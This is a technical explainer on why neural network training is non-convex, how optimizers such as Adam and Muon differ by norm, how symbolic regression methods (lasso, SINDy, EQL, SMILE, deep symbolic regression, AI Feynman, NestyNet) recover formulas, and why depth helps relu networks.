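The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, as the small network from the first section shows. The formula relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so its loss is zero. Swapping the parameters of its two units doesn't change the output, so two different settings have zero loss. Halfway between them, both units have a constant of −0.5 inside the relu and a multiplier of −0.5 outside it, and the formula becomes −relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5). Its outputs for the four possible inputs are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, when they should be 0, 1, 1 and 0. The loss is therefore well above zero halfway between two settings where it is zero, which cannot happen with a convex loss.

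Descent can also get stuck. Suppose both constants inside the relus start at −5, with the w's still at 1. Each relu then outputs 0 for all four inputs, and small changes to the w's, b's or v's have no effect on the output, so their slopes are all exactly zero. Gradient descent changes only the final constant c, which settles at 0.5, the average of the four targets. The network then outputs 0.5 for every input and stays there, even though the same nine parameters could fit the rule perfectly.

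Half of the convex proof still holds when the loss is not convex. If the loss is smooth, each step of size 1/L lowers it by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2L), and the loss cannot fall below zero, so the slopes must eventually become small. But slopes can be small at a poor stopping place, in a nearly flat region or at the best setting. No general theorem guarantees that descent will find the best formula in a network's candidate space, and networks can represent some functions that descent cannot find in practice. Even so, large networks routinely reach low losses, partly because they have surplus parameters.

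### Estimating the gradient from a batch

The exact gradient is an average over all the training data, and language models now train on trillions of tokens. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample, called a batch, for each step instead. If the batch has B examples and g_i is the gradient for example i alone, the estimate is

(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B)/B

The gradient computed on a random batch of examples equals the true gradient on average. When the examples are independent, its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, NVIDIA, 2026), so a batch four times as large halves the typical error.

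In the two-parameter example, the slopes at (0, 0) are (−3, −3) for the first point alone, (−20, −40) for the second and (1, −1) for the third. A step based on the third point would lower w1, although a step based on the average over all three would raise it. At the solution (1, 2) every point has zero error, so every individual gradient is zero and the noise disappears. Real data rarely allow a perfect fit. Without one, the gradient estimates keep moving the parameters even at the minimum, and the step size has to shrink for training to settle.

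A real training run takes surprisingly few steps. Khona and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens in batches of about 25 million tokens, or about 120,000 steps. The model had 250,000 times as many parameters as training steps.

### Steepest by what measure?

"Steepest" means the greatest fall in the loss for a given size of step, so it depends on how one measures size. A rule for measuring the size of a list or table of numbers is called a norm. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, showed that several popular training methods are the same procedure with different norms. Given a gradient g, choose the change Δw that minimises

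g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

The first term is the change in the loss predicted from the slopes, and the second penalizes large steps, with λ controlling the strength of the penalty. The norm determines the direction of the best step, and λ and the gradient determine its length.

Steepest descent is gradient descent when the norm is ordinary distance. If the norm is instead the largest change to any single parameter, changing every parameter by 0.1 is no bigger a step than changing just one by 0.1. The best step therefore moves every parameter by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called sign descent because it uses only the signs of the slopes.

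Adam, for years the standard method for training neural networks, is sign descent with averaging. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and changes the parameter by −η·m/√v. If the averages contain only the latest slope g, then m/√v is g/√(g²), which is the sign of g (1 or −1). Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that averaging makes the method more robust to noise from small batches, but they consider its exact role an open problem. AdamW, the usual version today, also moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each step.

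Sign descent with a fixed step size can keep jumping around near the minimum without reaching it. In the two-parameter example, it changes each parameter by 0.1 per step, going from (0, 0) up the diagonal to (1.6, 1.6) and then turning towards (1, 2). After 19 steps it reaches (1.3, 1.9), and from then on it alternates between that point and (1.2, 1.8). Its steps stay the same size near the bottom, whereas gradient descent's steps shrink as the slopes do.

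A third norm takes account of the fact that most of a network's parameters sit in tables, each of which turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The spectral norm of a table is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a list. Consider a gradient in the form of a small table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It triples the length of the list (1, 1) and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. Apart from their overall length and sign, the three norms give these steps:

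| Norm | Rows of the step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | Sign descent, the core of Adam |
| Spectral norm | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | The core of Shampoo and Muon |

The sign step acts only in the direction (1, 1), while the spectral step acts equally in (1, 1) and (1, −1). Any table is a sum of parts that each turn one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength, and the spectral step keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to 1. The reason is that the spectral norm limits how much a change in a table can alter its outputs. Bernstein and Newhouse use this limit to derive an upper bound on the new loss for a formula consisting of a single table and a squared error, and the spectral step minimises that bound.

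Shampoo, a method from 2018, reduces to the spectral step when its own averaging is off. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies momentum to the gradient and then makes the strengths nearly equal with a short calculation. After scaling the table so that no strength exceeds 1, it replaces each strength s by

3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

and repeats this five times. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.70. Matrix multiplication does this to every strength at once without ever working out the separate parts. When many settings fit the data perfectly, the choice of norm can also affect which one training reaches.

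### Muon in large training runs

Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no sudden jumps in the loss during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. In a smaller test of plain Muon, with 53 billion parameters, the attention scores, which set how strongly each token draws on the others, had quickly passed 1,000, a level that often leads to instability. Moonshot AI fixed this by checking the largest score after each step and, whenever it exceeded 100, scaling down the tables that produced it. In the full run, the scores hit that limit early on, then fell back into a normal range after about 30 per cent of training.

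Other developers have since adopted Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published training recipes use it as their main optimizer. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the models trained with methods of this kind.

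Muon's clearest advantage is that it learns more from the same amount of data. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models and two small image classifiers with both Muon and AdamW, five times each from matched starting points. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. Khona and colleagues found an advantage on models of up to 72 billion parameters, especially with very large batches, where AdamW deteriorated and Muon remained stable. Large batches matter because they let more processors share each step. Their 72-billion-parameter model scored higher with Muon than with AdamW on coding tests (an average of 63.5 against 59.0), but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, did slightly better than Muon on training loss.

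Each Muon step takes longer, and in small models this can cancel the gain. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the methods after equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language by 3 to 7 per cent, measured by average loss over the whole run. Muon's updates took 56 to 70 per cent of the training time, and AdamW's took 6 to 9 per cent. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. A setting picked at random from 23 gave a result that was on average 13.7 per cent worse than the best for Muon, against 7.5 per cent for AdamW.

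These timings are a poor guide to large models. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 30n³ operations for equalising the strengths of a square table with n rows, and about 6n² per token for the forward and backward passes. The extra work is therefore a fraction 5n/B of the rest, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. This fraction is nearly a half for the larger of the two small language models, with 384 rows and 4,096 tokens, but less than a thousandth for a table with 4,096 rows and a batch of 25 million tokens. Communication also takes time, because large models spread their tables over many processors and Muon has to bring the pieces together. Amsel and colleagues attribute Moonshot AI's success partly to the design of K2, which consists mostly of small expert tables that are easy to distribute. Their own improvements cut the time for a Muon update on a 7-billion-parameter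 model from 26 times that of AdamW to 4 times.

Muon also has a more basic limit, which sign descent showed near (1, 2). Setting all the strengths to 1 makes every step full-sized, even when the gradient is tiny. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which Muon moves toward the solution at a steady pace while gradient descent slows down as it approaches, but Muon then overshoots unless its step size keeps shrinking. In their test on a language model with 250 million parameters, runs that began with Muon and switched to AdamW near the end finished with a lower loss on held-out data than runs that used Muon throughout, even when the Muon-only runs gradually decreased the step size. The test used only one small model, and K2's developers got good results with Muon and a decreasing step size at a scale thousands of times larger.

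Muon also does worse at fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that models first trained with Adam got worse results when fine-tuned with Muon, and that limiting the size of the changes narrowed the gap. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the two methods. But *Muonᵖ* (2026) reports that Muon trailed Adam even when fine-tuning a model trained with Muon, so a mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Overshooting may also contribute, since fine-tuning starts from parameters that are already good, where full-sized steps can do the most damage.

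## Searching for a short formula with gradients

Gradient descent cannot choose directly between sin(x1) and x1·x2, because there is no small step from one to the other. One solution is to put both in the same formula, each with its own coefficient:

a·sin(x1) + b·x1·x2

Gradient descent can now raise a and lower b in small steps, and if b reaches zero, only the sine is left. Other methods use gradients to adjust, for example, the probability of proposing each operation, or only the constants in a formula that another method has proposed.

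### A fixed list of terms

The same idea works for a long list. A person chooses the candidate terms t1, …, tm in advance, such as the 286 monomials of degree 3 or less in ten inputs, perhaps with some sines and logarithms. An ordinary fit would give nearly every term a non-zero coefficient. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, discourages this by minimising

½·(mean squared error) + λ·(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wm|)

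where the w's are the coefficients, the bars mean size without sign, and λ is a positive number that a person chooses.

A single coefficient is enough to show why this produces exact zeros. Suppose the terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The objective then separates into one small problem for each coefficient. Apart from a constant, it is

½(w − a)² + λ|w|

where a is the best value of the coefficient without the penalty. The slope is w − a + λ when w is positive and w − a − λ when w is negative. With a = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the slope is 0.2 just above zero and −0.4 just below it. The total rises in both directions, so the minimum is at exactly zero. With a = 2, the minimum is at 1.7. In general, the penalty sets the coefficient to zero if a lies between −λ and λ, and otherwise moves it towards zero by λ.

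A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would shrink them without setting them to zero, because the slope of ½λw² falls to zero as w does. With the same λ, a coefficient of 0.1 would become 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077, and the term would stay in the formula.

The lasso also shrinks the coefficient from 2 to 1.7, an unwanted side effect that people often remove by refitting the surviving terms without the penalty. SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", uses a threshold instead of a penalty. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published it in 2016 as a way to find equations for how a system changes over time. It fits all the terms by ordinary least squares, deletes those with coefficients below the threshold, and refits the rest, repeating until no remaining coefficient is below the threshold.

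Both methods are fast. The lasso's objective is also convex, so descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But finding the smallest adequate set of terms is NP-hard, and neither method always finds it. When terms are correlated, the lasso may keep several where fewer would do.

The list itself limits both methods more strictly. Neither can produce 2·sin(3·x1·x2 + 0.4) from a list that contains only sin(x1·x2), because they can adjust only coefficients outside the sine, and the 3 and the 0.4 are inside it.

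### Networks made of mathematical operations

A neural network has adjustable numbers both inside and outside its functions. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) used this to build the Equation Learner (EQL), a network that people can read as an equation after training. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) calls it probably the first work of this kind.

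Each layer of EQL forms weighted sums of its inputs, as a relu network does, but then applies a mixture of operations to them. Some units leave their sum unchanged, some take its sine, cosine or sigmoid (the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1), and some multiply two sums together. With one sine unit and one multiplication unit, the formula is

c1·sin(p1·x1 + p2·x2 + p3) + c2·(q1·x1 + q2·x2 + q3)·(r1·x1 + r2·x2 + r3) + c3

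Gradient descent can adjust all of these numbers, including the ones inside the sine. With a second layer, the network can also take the sine of a product or multiply a sine by something else.

Martius and Lampert used the lasso's penalty to remove most of the connections. When the penalty was on from the start, many weights went to zero and stayed there, and weights hardly ever changed sign. So they left it off for the first quarter of training, turned it on, and turned it off again for the last twentieth, when they also held every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value at zero. The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, and the last stage lets those weights readjust to fit the data without it. They trained networks with many different settings and chose one that ranked well on both its error on held-out data and how few units it used.

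Their first test was a pendulum. The inputs were its angle and speed, each between −2 and 2, and the outputs were scaled versions of their rates of change. Within that range, EQL and an ordinary network both had errors close to the noise level of 0.01. On points up to twice as far out, EQL's error was 0.016 and the ordinary network's was 0.364. EQL had found the formulas 0.103·x2 and sin(−x1), which are almost exactly right.

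The network did much worse on another formula, ((1 + x2)·sin(πx1) + x2·x3·x4)/3. Martius and Lampert found that training settled on a wrong formula that used a cosine in nine runs out of ten. Its error within the training range was 0.01, as low as the correct formula's, but the average error far outside that range was 0.35. When they removed cosine from the available operations, every run found the correct formula. So adding an operation to the network can make it harder to find a formula that doesn't need that operation.

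EQL also had no division. On a pendulum attached to a moving cart, whose equations contain fractions, its error just outside the training range was more than three times the ordinary network's. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added a softened form of division that gradually becomes true division during training, and the new version learned the cart's equations. *SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) cites a test in which the new version recovered only 16.7 per cent of 96 textbook equations, even though the testers had left out equations with operations it lacked.

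### Why a nearly right answer is not enough

Nearly optimal weights are usually good enough in an ordinary neural network, but in symbolic regression they may give the wrong equation. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens by training a version of EQL from 20 random starting points on each of several simple formulas. With a penalty based on the square root of each weight's size, which favours zeros more strongly than the lasso's, the network found x² in 60 per cent of runs and e^(−x²) in 5 per cent. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights, applied through random gates, raised these rates to 75 and 15 per cent.

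One successful run is enough if people can recognise the correct equation. Kim and colleagues found that it usually has much lower error than the others outside the training range. But if each run has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 runs have only a 64 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance takes 59 runs. Kim and colleagues also point out that the method is no faster than other kinds of symbolic regression as problems grow.

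The main advantage of gradient descent is that it can train an equation and a neural network together. Kim and colleagues trained a system to add pairs of handwritten digits. An ordinary network turned each image into a number, and EQL combined the two numbers. The training pairs all had sums below 15. On pairs with larger sums, the system was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for a similar system with a ReLU network in place of EQL.

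### Gates and repeated pruning

SMILE, the system that Montazerin and colleagues built, has one or two layers of five units each: sine, multiplication, identity, logarithm and exponential. The multiplication unit raises each of its inputs to an adjustable power before multiplying them, so it computes z1^w1·z2^w2·…. Powers of 1 and −1 give division, and a single power of ½ gives a square root.

Every connection and every unit also has a gate, a multiplier s between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the weights. All the gates start half open, at 0.5. The penalty on each gate is

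s + s(1 − s) = 2s − s²

and its slope with respect to s is 2 − 2s. The penalty therefore pushes a nearly closed gate strongly towards zero and has almost no effect on a fully open one. After training, the program closes gates one at a time, starting with whichever matters least. It stops when closing another would lower R² too much. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average output.) It then refits the remaining constants and rounds each one to a simple value if this barely changes the output.

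Exact recovery depends heavily on the clean-up after training. When Montazerin and colleagues omitted either the closing of gates or the refitting of constants, the rate of exact recovery on physics equations fell by about 35 per cent. Omitting the rounding lowered it by about 15 per cent, as did omitting a preliminary step that checks whether the program should split off one input and fit it separately. Adding layers made predictions more accurate but did not raise the rate of exact recovery, because there were more connections to prune.

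On data without noise, SMILE came third in exact recovery, behind PySR (an evolutionary program) and ParFam (which fits the coefficients of fixed families of formulas). With 10 per cent noise, it came first. Montazerin and colleagues report that its recovery rate fell by at most 8 per cent as noise increased, compared with more than 30 per cent for PySR and ParFam. This fits poorly with the eleven equations they list as representative. SMILE recovered all of them without noise, but only four with 10 per cent noise.

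Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, start from a much larger network. Their program, nn-EQL, has two layers of operations chosen by the user, such as powers, roots, sines and logarithms. After training it, the program removes the connections that contribute least, retrains the rest, and repeats. Each round gives another candidate equation, and the program ranks them all by

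(N/2)·log(mean squared error) + λ·(number of connections left)

where N is the number of examples and a lower score is better.

It measures a connection's contribution by multiplying its weight by the average value that passes through it, then ignoring the sign. A small weight on a large number can therefore count for more than a large weight on a tiny one. But a sine that is positive as often as it is negative can average zero, so its measured contribution is zero even if the formula depends on it.

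Jacobson and colleagues tried nn-EQL on 31 of the 120 AI Feynman equations. All 31 learned formulas had an R² above 0.99 on test data, but only 19 had the right structure. In some of the other 12, the extra terms were negligible. In the formula learned for β(1 + α·cos θ), for example, the two correct terms accounted for nearly all of the output. Jacobson and colleagues add that PySR often recovers the exact structure more reliably than nn-EQL.

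### Training a generator to propose formulas

Deep symbolic regression, which Brenden Petersen and colleagues published in 2021, trains a neural network to propose formulas. The network writes each formula as an expression tree, one node at a time from the top, so (x1 + x2)·x3 becomes ×, +, x1, x2, x3. At each step it gives a probability for every operation and input that could come next, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program then tests the finished formula on the data and gives it a reward of 1/(1 + e), where e is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the outputs, so a perfect formula gets a reward of 1.

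The formula itself still has no slope, but the average reward does, because the probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters. Suppose there is a single choice, in which sine has probability p and earns a reward of 0.9, and multiplication has probability 1 − p and earns 0.5. The average reward is

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

If p is the sigmoid of a parameter θ, the slope of this average with respect to θ is 0.4·p(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is ½.

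There are too many long formulas to add up the reward of every one, so the program estimates the slope from the formulas it has tried. For each one, it multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of that formula's probability, a method called a policy gradient. In the example, the slopes of the logarithms are ½ for sine and −½ for multiplication, so a trial gives 0.45 for sine or −0.25 for multiplication. The average is 0.1, which matches the exact slope. Subtracting a typical reward, here 0.7, from each reward makes both trials give exactly 0.1, which removes the noise without changing the average.

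Since only the best formula matters in the end, Petersen and colleagues trained on just the highest-scoring proposals in each batch. Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding*, compared this with other methods on 12 short test formulas, running each method 100 times per formula:

| Method | Average recovery |
|---|---|
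| Plain policy gradient | 46.7% |
| Evolutionary search | 60.1% |
| Eureqa, a commercial evolutionary program | 73.9% |
| Deep symbolic regression | 83.6% |
| Generator combined with evolutionary search | 91.4% |

Mundhenk and colleagues developed a method that combines the generator with an evolutionary search. The generator's proposals start the search, and the best results go back into the generator's training. They explain that the generator easily gets stuck proposing similar formulas, while evolution produces more varied ones. No method ever found the formula x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y. A reward is a single number for the whole formula, so it doesn't show which part is wrong.

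### Evolving the structure and fitting the constants

Evolutionary programs keep a population of expression trees. They change some at random, swap branches between others, and keep mainly those that fit well. PySR and Operon, two widely used examples, choose operations this way and use numerical fitting only to adjust the constants. PySR uses gradients to improve the constants. It also runs several populations in parallel, simplifies their formulas, and occasionally moves formulas between populations.

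Without this fitting, a search could throw away the right structure because its constants were wrong. Suppose the data come from sin(3x), with x spread evenly from 0 to 2π, and the search tries sin(c·x) with c = 1. The mean squared error is 1, twice that of a formula that always outputs 0.

Gradient descent can still stop at the wrong value of c. At c = 1 the loss rises with c, so descent lowers c and stops near 0.65. It reaches 3 only if it starts between about 2.3 and 3.7, so a program may have to try several starting values before it rejects a structure.

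Ibata and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring part of a formula before the rest exists. For data from 2·sin(3·x1·x2 + 0.4) + 0.1·x3, their search can propose just x1·x2. The program then fits several simple functions of that product, including a sine with adjustable frequency and phase, and adds small multiples of other inputs if they improve the fit. The product scores well immediately because the fitting step finds the 3 and the 0.4, so the search doesn't have to.

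### Splitting the problem first

Another approach is to fit an ordinary neural network first and use it to break the problem into smaller ones. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced it in 2020 with AI Feynman, which they published along with the set of equations of the same name. The fitted network can estimate the output at points where there are no data, so a program can test whether the unknown function has a useful structure.

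The simplest such structure is a sum of separate parts, f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). The slope of f with respect to x is then g′(x), which doesn't depend on y. The mixed second derivative f_xy, which is the rate at which this slope changes with y, is therefore zero everywhere. Conversely, if f_xy is zero throughout a rectangular range of inputs, the slope in x depends only on x, so f must be a function of x plus a function of y. The program can then look for two formulas with one input each.

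For x² + sin(y), the mixed derivative is zero. For x²·sin(y) it is 2x·cos(y), but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The mixed derivative of log|f| is zero exactly when

f·f_xy − f_x·f_y = 0

where f_x and f_y are the slopes with respect to x and y. For x²·sin(y), both products equal 2x³·sin(y)·cos(y), so the function passes the test.

This test misses a product if a constant is added to it. For 1 + xy, the left-hand side is (1 + xy)·1 − y·x = 1 instead of 0. Ibata and colleagues therefore also look for a constant c such that f − c passes. Rearranging the equation gives c = f − f_x·f_y/f_xy, which is 1 at every point for 1 + xy. If the estimates of c vary widely from point to point, the program rejects the split.

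These tests require very accurate derivatives. If a network's output is wrong by 0.001·sin(50x)·sin(50y), the error in the output is never more than 0.001, but the error in its mixed derivative can reach 2.5. Ibata and colleagues therefore developed a new kind of network, NestyNet. On the AI Feynman equations, its mixed derivatives were typically about 1,200 times as accurate as those of an ordinary network trained with Adam, and 370 times as accurate after the ordinary network was trained further.

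The full program, NestyNet-SR, also tests for other structures. For μ·√(Bx² + By² + Bz²), it first separates μ from the rest. It then finds that the slopes with respect to Bx, By and Bz are always proportional to Bx, By and Bz, as they must be for any function of Bx² + By² + Bz². That leaves a function of this sum alone, which the program identifies as a square root.

NestyNet-SR recovered all 120 noise-free equations this way, using 2,000 training and 2,000 validation points for each. Half of them took six minutes or less on a single processor core. The program also received the physical units of the inputs and output, which rule out formulas such as those that add a length to a time. Ibata and colleagues note that in a typical problem with three basic units, this restriction can eliminate more than 95 per cent of candidate trees of depth 3.

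Noise reduced the number of equations it recovered, even though errors in the constants didn't count against it:

| Noise, relative to the spread of the outputs | Default selection | Stricter statistical selection | Stricter selection with extra proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 103 | 110 |
| 1% | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| 10% | 56 | 54 | 62 |

The stricter selection accepts a more complicated formula only if it fits data that the search never used clearly better. The extra proposals came from running the program on more data, which took five to eight times as much computation. The program still missed nearly half of the equations at 10 per cent noise.

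### Accuracy against length

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods on 24 data sets in an update of SRBench, the field's main benchmark. Half of the data sets have no known formula, and the other half come from scientific relationships, some measured and some simulated. The paper allowed up to six hours to tune each method's settings and one hour to train it, and repeated every experiment 30 times. It recorded R² on test data and the number of nodes in the formula.

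No method was best on every data set, and some that did poorly overall had the best result on a particular one. Aldeia and colleagues name the evolutionary programs Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD among the highest scorers on the data without known formulas, and note that most of the leading methods fit their constants separately. EQL was also tested, but they do not name it among the leaders. The results for exact recovery also favour evolutionary search, since EQL scored 16.7 per cent and PySR did better than nn-EQL. The main exception is SMILE's lead at high noise.

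On the scientific data, methods could usually gain accuracy only by making the formula longer. For almost every problem, no method found a formula that was both shorter and more accurate than the accepted law. The closest match to Newton's law of gravitation, from 30 simulated points with 10 per cent noise, was

0.34·m1/(0.83·m2 − 0.09/m1) + 1.13

One formula had an R² of 0.90, although it leaves out the distance between the bodies and divides by one of the masses. For Kepler's law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the length of its year, the closest match used a hyperbolic tangent and had an R² that rounds to 1.00, but the data included only six planets.

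The only law that any method recovered exactly was Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their pulsation period P. The recovered formula, −0.94·log P, has three nodes. That count implies that the data already contained the logarithm, so the method only had to find a straight line.

Aldeia and colleagues made some of these laws harder to find by rescaling each quantity to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In those units, a simple power such as a^1.5 becomes (s·a + m)^1.5, which adds two constants, and rescaling the output adds two more. A few noisy points may not be enough to justify the longer formula.

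### Data with no known short law

Every equation in the AI Feynman benchmark has a short exact answer. A high score therefore shows that a program can find a short law when there is one and the data are good, but not how often real data follow such a law. The inputs are also artificial. Aldeia and colleagues recount a criticism by Matsubara and colleagues that the benchmark samples them uniformly from standard ranges that don't match the physical situations the equations describe.

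Programs designed for textbook equations can do worse on other data. SMILE's typical R² was lower than that of several competitors on 57 data sets with no known formula. Montazerin and colleagues attribute this to SMILE's assumption that inputs combine in the simple ways common in physics.

A program will return a formula whether or not a short law exists. Jacobson and colleagues used 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals to try to predict a boundary's energy from the angle between the two crystals. No known formula covers the full range of angles. Separate runs of PySR gave different combinations of square roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, with R² on held-out data from about 0.60 to 0.93. The nn-EQL formula, with an R² of 0.79, used powers of the angle multiplied by powers of its sine. Jacobson and colleagues suggest treating the largest terms as hypotheses for further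 experiments, but when formulas for the same data disagree this much, a term's presence in one is weak evidence of a physical mechanism.

Short formulas can still be useful for real measurements. Martius and Lampert applied EQL to the energy of an X-ray line across the chemical elements, for which no exact formula is known. They trained it on elements up to atomic number 91 and tested it on 92 to 100. Its error was 0.0061, a third of an ordinary network's and about the same as the 0.0057 of a standard method that doesn't produce a short equation. The simplest formula it found was roughly proportional to the square of the atomic number, in line with a law that Henry Moseley discovered in 1913.

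Ibata and colleagues had a clearer success with the rotation of galaxies. Their program combined the gravitational pull of a galaxy's gas and stars into a single quantity, the gas term plus 0.56 times the star term. A curve based on this quantity, fitted to 34 galaxies, predicted accelerations in 14 others to within a factor of about 1.35. A network that could use the two inputs in any way was typically off by a factor of 4.5. The researchers chose a problem whose answer astronomers already knew, to test the method.

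Many data sets don't come with a few meaningful inputs like these. Jacobson and colleagues used images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing how stiffness varies across a piece of material, to predict the energy stored when the material deforms. PySR found a short formula in four of the 784 pixels, but its R² was only 0.434. They then trained nn-EQL together with a neural network that reduces each image to a few numbers, and obtained

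1.213·z1² + 2.274·z1·z2 + 11.363·z2 + 158.080

with an R² of 0.944. PySR did slightly better, at 0.958, when it too received numbers from a network trained to predict the energy. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network that processed the image. The equation has only four terms, but z1 and z2 are outputs of that network, and writing the formula out in terms of the pixels would make it enormously longer.

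## How a neural network covers nonlinear terms without listing them

A list of every term up to degree 3 in the wing's 203 inputs has over 1.4 million entries. A neural network does not need this list because each layer builds on the results of the layer before it.

### Reusing intermediate results

Suppose we start with a number x between 0 and 1, calculate 4x(1 − x), use the answer as the new x, and repeat. If x starts at 0.3, the first three results are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.9943. Each round takes one subtraction and two multiplications, so ten rounds take 30 operations.

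Multiplied out, one round is 4x − 4x², and two rounds are

16x − 80x² + 128x³ − 64x⁴

Each round of substituting 4x(1 − x) for x doubles the degree, and none of the terms cancel, so ten rounds give 1,024 monomials, and the largest coefficient has more than 780 digits. Leaving the brackets in place doesn't help much, because x appears twice in 4x(1 − x) and the written formula roughly doubles in length each round.

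| Rounds | Operations, storing results | Operations, written out in full | Monomials, multiplied out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 3,069 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 60 | 3,145,725 | 1,048,576 |

As with the layers of 100 units described earlier, the difference arises because an expression tree has to repeat a shared result wherever it is used. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the same repeated 4x(1 − x) to show how the formulas for derivatives can grow exponentially in length when a computer algebra program writes them out. *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation* (2019) attributes this growth to converting a computation with shared results into a tree, not to differentiation itself.

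Sharing doesn't shorten every formula. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table are both sums of n! products, and they differ only in their signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With ten rows, each has 3,628,800 terms. Elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, gives the ten-row determinant in under a thousand operations, and other short methods avoid division. The permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations.

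### Squares and products from relus

A plain relu network never multiplies two inputs together, but it can approximate their product. Let

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph looks like a tent. Applying t to its own output gives two tents side by side, each half as wide. A third round gives four. Adding these in shrinking proportions produces a smooth curve:

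x − x² = t(x)/4 + t(t(x))/16 + t(t(t(x)))/64 + …

At x = ¼, for example, the first two terms are 1/8 and 1/16 and the rest are zero. The total is 3/16, which equals ¼ − (¼)². Stopping after five terms leaves an error of at most 1/4,096. The five rounds use ten relus, not counting any that carry the running total forward.

Squares are enough to make products, because

x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²)/2

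More layers can then multiply these products together to approximate monomials of higher degree. Some networks have layers that multiply signals directly. Chrysos and colleagues point out that stacking N layers of degree 2 gives a polynomial of degree 2^N.

### What depth saves

Applying the tent function k times produces a graph with 2^k straight pieces and takes 2k relus. A single layer of w relus can make at most w corners, and so at most w + 1 pieces. Ten rounds make 1,024 pieces with 20 relus, while a single layer would need at least 1,023 relus to make as many. Each further layer of w relus multiplies the number of pieces by at most w + 1, because each relu can add at most one corner to a stretch where all its inputs are straight lines. Three layers can therefore make at most (w + 1)³ pieces. To match 60 rounds, which take 120 relus, each of the three layers would need at least 1,048,575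 relus.

Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that shallow networks cannot closely approximate such functions unless they have very many units. For every whole number k, there is a relu network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs from that of any relu network with at most k layers and 2^k units by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1. The deep network repeats the tent k³ + 4 times.

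The proof counts how often a graph crosses the height ½. Adding functions adds their crossings, whereas applying one function to the output of another can multiply them. A relu network with l layers and m units in total has at most 2(2m/l)^l stretches between crossings, so extra units increase the base and extra layers increase the exponent. If a shallow network crosses much less often than the tents do, it stays on one side of ½ while they cross back and forth many times, so it is on the wrong side about half the time.

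Other theorems show that depth helps when there are many inputs. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes functions, found by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, that two layers of moderate width can compute. One layer can approximate them only if its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

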